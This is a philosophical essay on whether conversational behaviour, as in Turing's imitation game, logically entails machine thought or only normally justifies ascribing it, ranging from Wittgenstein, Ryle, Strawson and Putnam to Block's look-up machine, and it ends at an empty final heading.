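# Criteria for Ascribing Thought to Machines: Logically Sufficient or Only Normally Sufficient

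## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers disagree about what would justify the judgement that a machine thinks. Some hold that certain observable facts about a machine would settle the matter, because it would be a contradiction for those facts to hold and the machine not to think. Others hold that the same facts justify the judgement only in normal circumstances, and that an unusual discovery about the machine can remove the justification. A third view is that behaviour is only evidence of thought, as dark clouds are evidence of rain. Much of the dispute goes back to two mid-twentieth-century sources, Alan Turing's proposal of a conversational test for machines and Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on the grounds we have for applying mental words to one another. In this debate, an ascription is a judgement that something has a mental property, such as that a machine thinks.

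Suppose a woman has exchanged letters with the same correspondent for twenty years. The replies take up what she wrote, tease her about old mistakes and give decent advice about her sister. She has never met the writer and has never thought to doubt that the writer thinks. Then she learns that her correspondent is a machine. This case is adapted from *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001) by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Harnad calls the usual conversational test the "pen-pal" version and insists that a candidate must be able to sustain the correspondence for a lifetime, with as many people as a real person could write to.

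The letters might prove that the machine thinks, in which case learning how it was built changes nothing. They might justify her in believing that it thinks until she learns some special fact that removes the justification, and then the question is whether its being a machine is such a fact. Or they might only make it likely that the machine thinks, to a degree that further facts can raise or lower. Harnad reads Turing as arguing that the news gives her no grounds to overrule the inference she had been making all along. But Harnad denies that this amounts to a proof. He also thinks that John Searle's later Chinese Room argument defeats the inference where the correspondent is only a computer running a program.

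### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game to replace the question whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. An interrogator sits in a separate room and exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, so that voices and looks cannot influence the judgment. The machine tries to make the interrogator take it for the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing first described the game with a man who pretends to be a woman, and he asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place.

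Turing claimed less for the game than people often suppose. He called it a "criterion for 'thinking'", more or less in passing, and did not offer it as a definition. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because its way of doing it was so different from a person's. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing said that his question was not the same as whether machines think, but was near enough for the purpose. He also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, and he expected ordinary talk about machines to have changed by then. The five minutes and the 70 per cent are part of the forecast, so someone who accepts the test can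 choose different numbers.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive argument, and relied instead on how we treat each other. Nobody can become another person to check whether that person thinks, and instead of arguing about it forever we keep to what he called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also pointed out that examiners already play a version of the game when they question a student aloud to find out whether the student understands the material or has merely memorised it.

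Commentators disagree about whether Turing thought success in the game would guarantee thought. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, argues that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, whatever plays the game well thinks. A definition would have committed him to the same claim about every possible world, including worlds with machines that nobody could build in ours. McDermott agrees that Turing was not offering a definition, but says he cannot see what difference the possible worlds make. Their disagreement is part of the wider dispute, because a logically sufficient criterion must hold in every possible world.

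Machines now do well at some versions of the game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right in only 27 per cent of cases, far below Turing's 70. In a Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, about what guessing would give. But *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), which kept closely to Turing's own instructions, found that only one participant mistook the model for a person, and it calls claims of a pass premature. So the result seems to depend a good deal on how researchers run the game.

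These experiments bear on whether a machine can pass the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* separates that question from what a pass would show. Someone could accept every figure above and still think the test is worthless, or think the test is excellent and doubt that any machine has yet passed a proper one.

### Four readings of the test

The same entry sets out four things that someone might mean by offering the test as a test of thought:

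1. A thing thinks if, and only if, it can pass.
2. It is logically impossible to pass without thinking, though a thing might think and fail.
3. Passing is a criterion of thought, meaning a sufficient condition that admits exceptions.
4. Passing makes it more probable, by some amount, that the thing thinks.

Hardly anyone defends the if-and-only-if reading. It matters mostly because some familiar objections apply only to it. Critics call the test chauvinistic, for instance, because an intelligent creature might refuse to play games of pretence or might share too little of our way of life to chat with us. An honest machine would also lose as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. These points are true, but they are consistent with the claim that anything that passes the test thinks.

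On the entailment reading, that claim holds as a matter of logic. Supporters of this reading tend to require more than five minutes of conversation. They may require behaviour indistinguishable from a person's over a whole lifetime, which is why the example above runs to twenty years. The best-known objection to this reading is Ned Block's look-up machine, which converses by retrieving stored replies.

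On the criterial reading, the letters count in favour of thought but are not enough on their own to establish it. The encyclopedia's version draws on Wittgenstein's remark that an inner process needs outward criteria. It requires that the behaviour, perhaps together with other truths about the machine, entail that the machine thinks. This is weaker than entailment by behaviour alone, because the other truths might concern the machine's construction or history. A still weaker version requires only that the behaviour justify the ascription by default. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes this view of today's language models, holding that it is appropriate to ascribe mental states to something that seems to have them, although further considerations can in principle defeat the ascription.

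On the probabilistic reading, one short game against inexpert opponents is weak evidence of thought, and many long games against skilled ones are strong evidence. The encyclopedia entry favours this reading as an account of Turing's own view, and suggests that it may not differ importantly from the criterial reading. But the two readings differ in where the support comes from. If sensible conversation is a criterion of thought, someone who sees in it no reason at all to speak of thought has not fully learned the word. If it is only probable evidence, its weight might rest entirely on what experience has shown about things that converse, and experience could have shown something different.

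### Kinds of sufficiency

"Sufficient" covers three relations here, and arguments about machines go wrong when they slide between them.

P is logically sufficient for Q if it is impossible, given what the terms mean, for P to hold and Q to fail. For example, being an unmarried man of marriageable age is logically sufficient for being a bachelor. New information may reveal that a man has a wife, but if he is an unmarried man of marriageable age, no further information could show that he isn't a bachelor.

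P is nomically sufficient for Q if the laws of nature rule out P without Q, even though P without Q involves no contradiction. Warming an ice cube to fifty degrees at ordinary air pressure is nomically sufficient for its melting. Ice that stayed solid at that temperature would involve no contradiction, but it would require different laws of nature.

P is normally sufficient for Q if P justifies judging that Q unless some special circumstance defeats it. A wall's looking red is normally sufficient for its being red. Someone looking at the wall may judge that it is red without first ruling out coloured lamps, trick glass or an eye disorder, unless she has reason to suspect one of them. *Justification and Defeat* explains that reasons of this kind create a presumption in favour of their conclusion. The law works in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Defeasible Reasoning*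 recalls that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew attention to conditions that can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the case meets the standard definition. Signing at gunpoint would be an example.

Logical and nomic sufficiency concern what can happen, whereas normal sufficiency concerns what someone is justified in judging. Letters like the woman's might be nomically sufficient for thought because of some law about information storage that she has never heard of, but that law would not help justify her judgment until she had some reason to believe in it.

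### Criteria and symptoms

A criterion is a ground for applying a concept because of what the concept means, whereas a symptom is evidence only because experience has shown a correlation. Wittgenstein gives a medical example in the *Blue Book*. Suppose doctors define angina, here a disease of the throat, as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding the bacillus in a patient's blood is then the criterion, and an inflamed throat is a symptom. Someone who asks "What makes you think so?" is typically requesting evidence, as Hertzberg observes in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, whereas someone who requests a criterion is asking when we would say such a thing at all.

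In the angina example, the bacillus seems to settle the diagnosis, given the definition, and not merely count in favour of it. Crispin Wright complains in *Anti-realist Semantics* (1982) that the *Blue Book* does not always distinguish a criterion from a sufficient condition, and he singles out this passage. Pain is a better example of what later philosophers meant by a criterion. A man who groans and clutches his leg gives us a ground for saying that he is in pain, and anyone who learns the word learns to treat such behaviour as a ground, even though an actor can groan without being in pain.

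According to Wright's *Second Thoughts about Criteria* (1984), the orthodox interpretation holds that criteria are necessarily good evidence for a statement, and so help to fix its meaning, but that further information can always defeat them. It also holds that criteria can yield knowledge that withstands scepticism. Wright doubts that this combination of claims is even coherent.

The phrase "logical criterion" has the same ambiguity. Some writers use it for a ground that entails the ascription, others for any ground based on meaning rather than on observed correlations. Showing that conversation is a logical criterion of thought in the looser sense does not show that a conversing machine must think, and much of the dispute is about whether one can argue from the looser claim to the stricter one. "Conventional criterion" is a safer name for the looser idea, a ground that the rules for using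 a word license in normal cases. Calling a criterion conventional does not imply that anyone could change the rule at will, or that the ascription is less than literally true.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a further fact that removes the justification a ground would otherwise give. McGrath stresses in *Undercutting Defeat* that the ground itself remains. The letters in the drawer make as much sense as they ever did, but they may no longer justify a belief about whatever produced them.

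The philosopher John Pollock divided defeaters into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the judgement is false. For example, a wall looks red, but an honest decorator reports that he painted it white. An undercutting defeater removes the ground's support for the judgement without being evidence that the judgement is false. If the viewer instead notices a red lamp shining on the wall, she can no longer rely on how it looks, but she has no reason to think it is some other colour, because red walls also look red under red lamps. James Moor's example, quoted in the encyclopedia entry on the Turing test, describes an undercutting defeater for machines. If a hidden human turns out to have operated the machine by remote control, the conversation no longer supports any conclusion about the machine, although the discovery does not show that the machine cannot think.

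### What the description may contain

The question would be trivial if the facts about a machine could include the fact that it has a mind, since those facts would then entail that it has one. The encyclopedia entry therefore limits the additional facts to ones that a speaker can state without mental vocabulary such as "understands", "means", "believes" and "intends", though it notes that there may be other ways to avoid triviality. The allowed facts include the marks on the page, their order and timing, the machine's circuits, its program, and the history of how engineers made it.

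The restriction excludes more than it seems to. The description of the letters above said that the correspondent teased and advised, and both words arguably already credit it with intentions. Even "sensible" needs care. A neutral description would be that the machine printed certain strings of words in reply to certain others, and that ordinary readers could not tell the result from a person's letters. Readers' reactions are mental facts about the readers, but using them presupposes nothing about the machine's mind.

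Thinking must also be distinguished from being conscious, that is, from having experiences. *Deflating Deflationism* lists beliefs, desires and intentions as mental states and mentions consciousness as a further capacity, and one can ask whether a machine has those states without settling whether it is conscious. Turing granted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question. Harnad is less willing to separate the two. He would drop the word "thinking" as equivocal and ask whether there is anyone in the machine having experiences, though he does not require it to write each letter consciously.

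*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* replies to those who make consciousness the deciding mark of thought. The argument is that if we judged by consciousness, we ought to doubt whether other people think, because we have no direct access to their consciousness. We don't doubt it, so we apparently judge by something else. This relies on the fair demand that any criterion for machines should apply to people in the same way. But it concerns only how we tell that something thinks, so it could still be true that nothing thinks without being conscious. A philosopher who denies that a machine thinks because it lacks experiences has to argue for that connection separately.

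## Arguments that some criteria must be logically sufficient

Philosophers who think that behaviour can settle whether someone thinks have mostly argued from the meaning of mental words. The behaviourist argument is about what these words mean, another is about how children learn them, and a third, by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, is about what a speaker must be able to do before he can apply them to himself. All three are primarily about people, and only the behaviourist argument would show that the right behaviour entails thought.

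### The behaviourist analysis

Logical behaviourism is the view that statements about minds mean the same as statements about what people do and would do. Its best-known source is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The visitor mistakes the university for one more building, when it is just the way the places he has seen are organised. Ryle thought that philosophers make the same mistake when they look for a mind behind intelligent behaviour. On his account, to say that a woman knows French is to say that she is disposed to do things such as follow a French film, correct a menu and laugh at the right point in a joke. A disposition is a tendency to do something if certain conditions arise, and a thing can have one without ever showing it, as a glass can be brittle even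 if nobody ever drops it.

The argument for entailment then runs as follows:

1. To say that someone is in a mental state is to say that she is disposed to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances.
2. A speaker can describe those ways and circumstances without using mental words.
3. If two statements say the same thing, one cannot be true while the other is false.
4. So anything that has the right dispositions, described without mental words, must be in the mental state.

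The argument depends on its first two premises. Ayer (1963), in *The Concept of a Person*, explains why someone might accept the first. Our only ground for ascribing experiences to other people is their physical condition and behaviour, so the behaviourist assumes that this is all we can be talking about. The behaviourist also assumes that mental words must mean the same when we apply them to ourselves, and concludes that our own experiences are nothing more than physical condition and behaviour. The dualist, who takes mind and body to be distinct, shares the assumption about sameness of meaning but reasons in the opposite direction. It seems obvious to him that he is not describing his behaviour when he says he has a headache, so he infers that he is not describing other people's behaviour when he says they have one.

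The behaviourist argues that because behaviour is our only ground for ascribing thought, we are talking about behaviour when we ascribe it. This inference looks weak. A detective's only ground for saying that the butler was in the pantry may be a footprint, but the detective is talking about the butler.

If the argument were sound, it would establish strict entailment. But the entailing facts would be dispositions, and nobody observes a whole disposition. Twenty years of letters from a machine are a finite sample of what it would write. The woman who received them would still have to infer by induction that it would have answered sensibly the thousands of questions she never asked. Behaviourism would remove only the further inference from the disposition to thought. Once she had established the disposition, opening up the machine could tell her nothing more about whether it thinks.

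### The argument from learning

A child cannot learn the word "pain" quite as he learns the word "rose", because his teacher can see a rose but cannot see his pain. Some philosophers have concluded that the meaning of a word for a mental state must include the link between that state and its public signs.

1. Children learn the words for mental states from other people.
2. A teacher cannot inspect a child's mental states, so she has to go by public signs, such as what the child does and what has just happened to him.
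3. If the signs were not tied to the meaning of the word, the teacher could not know when to tell the child that it applied, and he could not learn it.
4. Children do learn such words.
5. So the signs are tied to the meaning.

The argument's conclusion is only that some connection between the signs of pain and the word "pain" is more than a correlation people happen to have noticed. The argument contains no reference to dispositions and no claim that "pain" means groaning.

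Hardy (1974), in *Subjective Experiences*, an Oxford thesis, rejects the third premise. He borrows the term "teaching links" from the philosopher David Pears for the signs teachers rely on. He argues that teaching works as long as similar sensations in fact go with similar causes and behaviour. He admits that if they did not, the language of sensations would be impossible to teach, or at least useless for telling one another what we feel. But he thinks they do, and that this can be a plain fact about human beings. He also observes that pointing at a rose guarantees less than it seems to, since the pupil might take the word to stand for something else about the rose, though perhaps a teacher can clear up that kind of misunderstanding more easily.

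Even if we set aside Hardy's objection, the argument doesn't show that each correct application is entailed. Suppose a girl is learning the word "thinking". Her father sees her pause over a jigsaw, turn a piece round and look for where it fits, and he says, "You're thinking." One time in twenty he is wrong, because she is daydreaming while her hands move, but she will learn the word anyway. If he were wrong as often as he was right, with no pattern to his mistakes, she probably would not. So learning the word requires signs that are right often enough, which is consistent with any particular sign being misleading.

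This kind of argument can also confuse "Necessarily, if people learned a word from certain signs, those signs were mostly right" with "Necessarily, those signs are mostly right". Someone who has crossed a city with the help of a map may infer that the map was fairly accurate. The map could have been inaccurate, but then it would not have helped. Hardy's contingent match between states and signs satisfies the first claim.

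A related argument is about how a speaker continues to use a word correctly after learning it. If the connection between a sensation and its signs is only contingent, a man who says he has the sensation can rely only on his impression that he has it. He cannot tell being right from seeming right, so he is not following a rule for the word at all. Hardy replies that if a man's memory has proved reliable in public matters, he can trust it in private ones without further supervision. He adds that a man can also check his impression against the teaching links, since their presence makes it overwhelmingly likely that the impression is correct. If this is right, a speaker needs only checks that usually work.

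### Strawson's logically adequate criteria

Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) takes a different starting point. Chapter 3 is about what he calls P-predicates, expressions that we apply to people and that imply consciousness. *The Logical Character of P-Predicates* quotes his examples, which include "is thinking hard", so the argument is supposed to cover thought as well as pain. Strawson does not set it out in steps, and the following is a reconstruction:

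1. A person can ascribe mental states to himself only if he is prepared to ascribe them, in the same sense, to others.
2. To be prepared to do that, he must be able to pick out other subjects and must know some way of telling what states they are in.
3. He could not pick them out if they were pure minds without bodies, so he must go by their bodies and behaviour.
4. He cannot have discovered from his own case that behaviour of a certain kind goes with a certain state, because he would then have been ascribing states to himself before he was able to ascribe them to others.
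5. So, for at least some mental predicates, behaviour is more than an inductive sign. It supplies logically adequate criteria.

The fourth step targets the argument from analogy, in which each of us notices that his own pains go with his own groans and infers that other people's groans go with pains. Ayer explains that earlier critics thought one case was a weak basis for generalising about everybody. Strawson objects that the argument cannot start, because anyone who offers it already relies on the ability he is trying to justify.

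Strawson is not a behaviourist, since he agrees that calling a man depressed does not simply mean that he behaves, or is disposed to behave, in certain ways. Other people judge from his behaviour that he is depressed, while the man himself can say so without observing his behaviour, and Strawson thinks both uses are essential to such words. Certain behaviour could still entail depression without being what the word means, just as being scarlet entails being red although "red" does not mean "scarlet". But Strawson's argument probably doesn't require this entailment.

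His own wording is cautious. In the passage that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Other Minds* (2003) quotes, he says that for some of these predicates the ways of telling must be "in some sense logically adequate criteria", but he does not say in what sense. Philosophy Now explains the phrase as "in principle reliable", which is much weaker than entailment. The argument also supports only this weaker reading. By the second premise, a speaker needs a way of telling what other people are thinking or feeling, and a way of telling can sometimes fail. For example, looking is a way of telling what colour a wall is, even though trick lighting can mislead us.

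The first premise is also weaker than it appears. Strawson concedes in a footnote that a predicate might be true of only one individual. Latta, in *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, illustrates this with a being who is the only conscious thing in the universe. It might often say "I feel lonely" and never have occasion to say "It feels lonely". Latta therefore takes "prepared to ascribe" to mean only that the speaker knows when it would be correct to apply the word to others. He derives this from the general point that a predicate such as "is angry" or "is tall" can in principle apply to any number of things. If a speaker had no idea when "is angry" would be correctly applied to anyone else, then for him it could apply to only one thing, and it would not be a predicate. The MIT notes cite the same footnote as a reason to be less impressed by the premise, since it is now just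 one instance of a requirement on every predicate.

If so, the premise does not seem to support the claim about ways of telling. A person may know what would make a statement true without having any way to find out whether it is true. For example, everyone understands the statement that the number of fish in the sea at noon yesterday was even, but nobody can check it. Similarly, I might understand that "is in pain" would be true of another man if he had the same sort of thing that I have when I burn my hand, yet have no way of telling whether he has it. Strawson needs a reason to rule this out. He might reply that "the same sort of thing" is empty unless something settles when two people have it, but that reply is disputed. Hardy, for example, thinks that the question whether two people's experiences are alike makes sense and has an answer, whether or not anyone can discover it.

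### Shoemaker's weaker conclusion

Even if these doubts can be met, the learning argument and Strawson's argument support at most a claim about our judgements taken together. This conclusion is usually associated with Shoemaker's *Self-Knowledge and Self-Identity*. On this view, it is a necessary truth, rather than something we learned from experience, that judgements resting on the right criteria are generally correct, but not that any particular one is.

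Banknotes show how the general claim can hold without the particular one. Forgers copy genuine notes, so not every banknote that has ever existed could have been a forgery. But this does not guarantee that the note in a shopkeeper's hand is genuine, and she may have good reason to check it.

The weaker conclusion, that our judgements of this kind could not all be wrong, rules out the sceptic who grants that people talk, plan and solve puzzles exactly as they seem to, but suggests that perhaps nobody but himself has ever had a thought. It also explains why we need not collect a sample of thinkers, establish that they think, and measure how often they converse before judging that someone thinks. But it does not show that a particular judgement could not be wrong, as a logically sufficient criterion would have to.

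### Putnam's objection

The behaviourist argument makes a stronger claim than the other two, and it faces an objection that they don't. Putnam (1964) argues in *Robots* that no list of dispositions can amount to knowing something, because knowing affects behaviour only through other mental states. Knowing is therefore unlike a university, which, as Ryle said, does consist of a specifiable arrangement of buildings, administrators, professors and students.

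Suppose a woman knows that the library closes at six. The obvious disposition is to say "six" when someone asks her when it closes. But if she is after the same book as the questioner, she may say "eight", so the behaviourist adds the condition that she wants to answer correctly. She may also have thought the question was about the museum, so he adds that she is not confused. The second premise of his argument forbids mental words, so he has to analyse both of these conditions as dispositions too. But a woman who wants to answer correctly is disposed to do so if she knows the answer and there is nothing she wants more, so his analysis of knowing now relies on the concept of knowing.

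Adding more behaviour to the criteria brings in more wants and beliefs. For example, a woman sets off for the library at half past five only if she wants to go there and believes that the walk takes less than half an hour. The same behaviour can also fit different mental states. A woman who says "eight" when asked the library's closing time may believe that it closes at eight and be telling the truth, or know that it closes at six and be lying.

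The behaviourist's best reply is to remove the circle by defining mental words together instead of one at a time. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 together fix the values of x and y, though neither equation does so alone. In the same way, the behaviourist can say that ordinary talk contains a rough theory of the mind that defines all its terms at once. Putnam's sample principles for anger are that an angry man will behave aggressively unless he has strong reasons to hold back and some skill at controlling himself, that insults tend to provoke anger, and that most people are not very good at controlling strong anger. To say that someone is angry would then be to say that he is in a state related to his other states, to what happens to him and to what he does in the way the whole theory describes.

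Putnam grants that something like this theory may exist, but doubts that it can supply the whole meaning of the words. If it did, and if it made testable claims, it could turn out to be false, and then there would be no such thing as anger or pain. It would also make sense to say "I think that I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure", because the speaker might be unsure of the theory. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend was willing to accept that there might be no pains in the ordinary sense, but Putnam finds this incredible. He also argues that people use mental words to report on themselves, that this use is part of what the words mean, and that relations among the words cannot account for it. This is close to Strawson's insistence that such words have a first-person use.

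The worry about certainty is weaker for thought than for pain, because people are often unsure whether they know something, or even whether they want something. For example, "I think I know when the library closes, but I'm not sure" is ordinary English.

A greater difficulty for the behaviourist is the word "state". If it means a physical state, then calling a man angry implies that his anger has a physical counterpart, and Putnam thinks we obviously imply no such thing. If it means anything we might call a state, then the claim that anger is a state is empty. Putnam considers a compromise in which the word means whatever physical states investigators find that fit the theory, if they find any. But a behaviourist can hardly accept this, because it makes thought depend on what goes on inside a person as well as on behaviour. Functionalism, the later view that defines mental states by their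 causal roles, went in that direction.

The behaviourist can instead give up the translation and keep the entailment. He can say that even if no one can spell out "she knows that the library closes at six" in terms of behaviour, anyone with her complete set of dispositions, in every possible circumstance, must have thoughts. Putnam's circle shows only that a certain kind of definition fails, so it does not refute this claim about what is possible. But the translation was the behaviourist's argument for the entailment, and without it he needs a new one.

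### From people to machines

Putnam observes that a robot could also have internal states that are related to one another, and only indirectly to its behaviour, as a psychological theory requires. He leaves open whether such a robot would really know anything. But the fact that knowing can't be defined in terms of behaviour doesn't show that machines lack knowledge, since it can't be defined that way for people either.

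Strawson's argument gives only limited support for ascribing thought to machines. A robot is a physical object that a speaker can pick out, so the objection to bodiless minds does not apply to it. But the same is true of a stone, so this does not show that mental predicates apply to robots. Strawson says it is natural for us to see one another as persons because we act on each other "in accordance with a common human nature". A machine that only prints replies does little of this, and part of the dispute is whether a machine shares enough of our nature for the same criteria to apply.

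Something similar is true of the argument from learning. Children learned to use "thinking" from people, and perhaps from animals, and their teachers had no reason to say whether the same signs would count in the same way for a machine. Similarly, we can teach "noon" by pointing out when the sun is highest, but at the North Pole in midsummer the sun circles at almost the same height all day. A competent speaker who goes there may be unable to work out from what she was taught when it is noon. "Thinking" may carry over to machines more smoothly, since nobody taught her to check what a thinker was made of, but showing this would take more than the facts about how she learned the word.

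Shoemaker's weaker conclusion has the same gap. Our judgements about thought could be right about nearly all the people we meet and wrong about every machine, and still be generally correct. So a person can, without contradiction, accept that ordinary ascriptions of thought are bound to be mostly true and doubt every ascription to a machine.

The behaviourist argument is the only one that would apply in full to machines, so it is the natural support for the entailment reading of Turing's test. On a behaviourist analysis, anything with the right dispositions thinks, including a machine, and facts about the machine's construction would matter only as evidence of how it would behave. To refute this claim, a critic would have to describe something that has all the right dispositions but does not think.

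## The look-up machine: conversation without thought

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that can converse sensibly on any topic for an hour by finding each reply in a list that people wrote beforehand. If such a machine is possible and does not think, then the ability to converse does not entail thought. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another.

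### The definition Block attacks

The crudest behavioural definition equates intelligence with passing Turing's test. Block thinks this is too easy a target. It makes the test infallible by definition, so nobody could sensibly ask whether a machine that passed had just been lucky. It also makes intelligence depend on how gullible the judges are. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would respond with a question about what else came to mind about the father, because "father" ranked above "everybody" in its list. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

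So Block repairs the definition for the behaviourist. He replaces the judge with a requirement that replies be "sensible", and supposes for the sake of argument that someone can define "sensible" without using mental words. He doubts that anyone can, and in a later essay, excerpted in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he treats giving sensible responses as itself a mental notion. But the concession only helps the behaviourist, so a counterexample that works despite it is more damaging.

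Block also replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so. A disposition is roughly a set of conditionals of the form "if the input is *i*, the output is *o*". The conditionals for a capacity also mention internal states, as in "if the system is in state *s* and the input is *i*, the output is *o*". A paralysed woman is not disposed to answer questions, but she would answer them if her muscles worked. A prisoner who plays stupid would answer well if he wanted to. Both have the capacity to reply sensibly. Block allows the behaviourist to mention the internal states as long as he describes them in physiological or similar terms.

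On the repaired definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. The usual counterexamples to behaviourism, such as an actor who groans perfectly without being in pain, do not apply to it, because pretending perfectly to be intelligent would itself seem to require intelligence.

### How the machine finds its replies

English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of conversations two parties could type in an hour is also finite. Block imagines a large, clever and well-funded team that lists every such conversation in which all of one party's remarks are sensible. To make the remarks convincing, the team gives that party a definite personality, perhaps that of Block's Aunt Bertha answering silly questions at a keyboard. The replies need not be clever, and even nonsense is a sensible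 reply if the judge asks for it.

To see how the retrieval works, suppose the judge can open with only two remarks and follow up with only two. The complete list then has four rows.

| Row | Judge's opening | Stored reply | Judge's next remark | Stored reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is it raining? | I can't see a window. | Why? | They've put me in a cupboard. |
| B | Is it raining? | I can't see a window. | Are you sure? | I'd have noticed one. |
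| C | Do you like chess? | Only when I win. | Why? | I sulk when I lose. |
| D | Do you like chess? | Only when I win. | Are you sure? | Ask my nephew. He hides the board. |

The judge types "Do you like chess?" The machine compares those letters with the beginning of each row and rules out A and B. It picks C or D at random and prints the second entry, "Only when I win." The judge types "Are you sure?" The machine now compares the whole conversation so far with the beginning of each row. Only D matches, so it prints D's last entry, the remark about the nephew.

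The same question, "Are you sure?", would have brought a different answer if the judge had opened by mentioning the rain. The machine therefore seems to remember the topic, although it only matches longer and longer strings of letters. It would work just as well if someone replaced every sentence with a number.

Block also describes the list as a tree, with one stored reply for each point the conversation can reach. The tiny version has two replies at the first level and four at the second, and a third exchange would add eight more. McDermott notes that the judge's remarks determine the machine's remarks in such a tree, so the machine needs to match only what the judge has typed. He adds that the list must also store timings, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, or her speed will reveal the machine.

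Unlike this list, Block's full list has entries for everything a judge could type in an hour. The hour is only an example, because the team could in principle write a list long enough for a test of any fixed length.

### Why one possible case is enough

The argument against entailment is short:

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks whatever is logically sufficient for thought, nothing could possibly have that capacity without thinking.
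2. The look-up machine could possibly exist, and it would have the capacity.
3. The look-up machine would not think.
4. So the capacity is not logically sufficient for thought.

Teaching slides from the University of Florida reduce this argument to a single premise, that the machine can pass the test without using any intelligence to produce its replies. But the claim that the machine is possible should be kept separate from the claim that it does not think, because different critics reject each one. Block himself has no doubt that the machine does not think, and says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

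The argument doesn't depend on how likely the machine is. Suppose someone defines a genuine banknote as one that no test can tell from the central bank's own notes. A perfect forgery would satisfy the definition without being genuine, so the definition is wrong, even if no one ever makes such a forgery.

Appealing to capacities instead of actual behaviour does not help either. If thought were a matter of actual behaviour alone, a device that printed letters at random and by chance produced an hour of good conversation would be a simpler counterexample. Requiring a disposition or capacity excludes that device, because it would probably have printed gibberish if the judge had asked something else. But it does not exclude the look-up machine, which has a reply ready for every question the judge might have asked. If the woman who received letters for twenty years had been writing to a look-up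 machine with a long enough list, any other letter she might have sent would have brought an equally good reply.

Block compares his machine with a two-way radio. A radio also gives sensible replies, but only because a person at the other end hears the questions, so the capacity to reply is not the radio's own. By contrast, the people who wrote the look-up machine's replies never receive any signal from the judge and may all be dead by the time the conversation starts.

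### From an hour's typing to a whole life

Block says the look-up method would also work for a robot that walks, cooks and recognises faces. This is his reply to a behaviourist who might object that intelligent behaviour includes more than typed conversation. Later writers call the humanoid version Blockhead.

The extension works only if the robot's possible inputs are finite in number, as typed remarks are. Block thinks that physiology supports this, but his main argument is about the concept of intelligence. He imagines Martians who are very like us except that their eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent just because of their eyes. If each picture is, say, ten dots by ten, it has 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions, and a series of *n* pictures has (2<sup>100</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is huge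 but finite for any finite life. A team could in principle list every series of pictures, together with every series of sounds, pressures and so on, and store a suitable movement as the response at each point.

McDermott quotes the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who describe a tree like this for a creature's entire life, beginning with every combination of light, pressure and gravity that could affect its body at the first moment. McDermott finds the idea hard to follow. If the tree covers only physically possible lives, whoever writes it has to work out the physics of everything nearby, including an aeroplane whose noise the creature might comment on and its opponent at table tennis. If the tree covers every mathematically possible series of inputs, nearly all of them are meaningless noise, and he says he can no longer conceive of it. This is a fair complaint about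 how anyone would decide what to put in the tree, but it doesn't seem to reveal a contradiction. McDermott sets the whole-life version aside partly because anything we conclude about thought in the typed version should carry over to it.

### Whether the machine is possible

Most people's first objection is that nobody could build the machine, since by Block's own rough count the list would have more rows than the universe has particles. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, argues that no memorising machine could pass Turing's test. If the obstacle is physical, it affects how good the test is as evidence, but not the argument that passing it doesn't entail thought, because behaviourists offered their definitions as accounts of meaning, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute such an account.

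A defender could give up the claim about meaning and say instead that a law of psychology links sensible conversation to thought. Block answers that any laws his machine breaks are presumably laws of physics, since they concern how much information fits into a space and how fast it can travel. In a world where matter was infinitely divisible, the list might fit inside a robot's head, and people with minds exactly like ours might live alongside the robot. The laws of human psychology would hold in that world, but the supposed law about conversation would fail. Block's answer assumes that the machine doesn't think there. A critic who believed it did would say the two worlds have different laws of thought.

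Some philosophers distrust imaginary cases altogether, but the look-up machine seems safer than most. Ian Phillips's review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, a 2019 collection edited by Adam Pautz and Daniel Stoljar, quotes David Wiggins's warning that not every story corresponds to a possible world. We can enjoy a film about time travel, for example, even if time travel is incoherent. But anyone can run the four-row version of the look-up machine with a pencil, and the full version uses the same procedure with more rows. It is hard to see at what number of rows the description would start to contradict itself.

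### Whether the machine thinks after all

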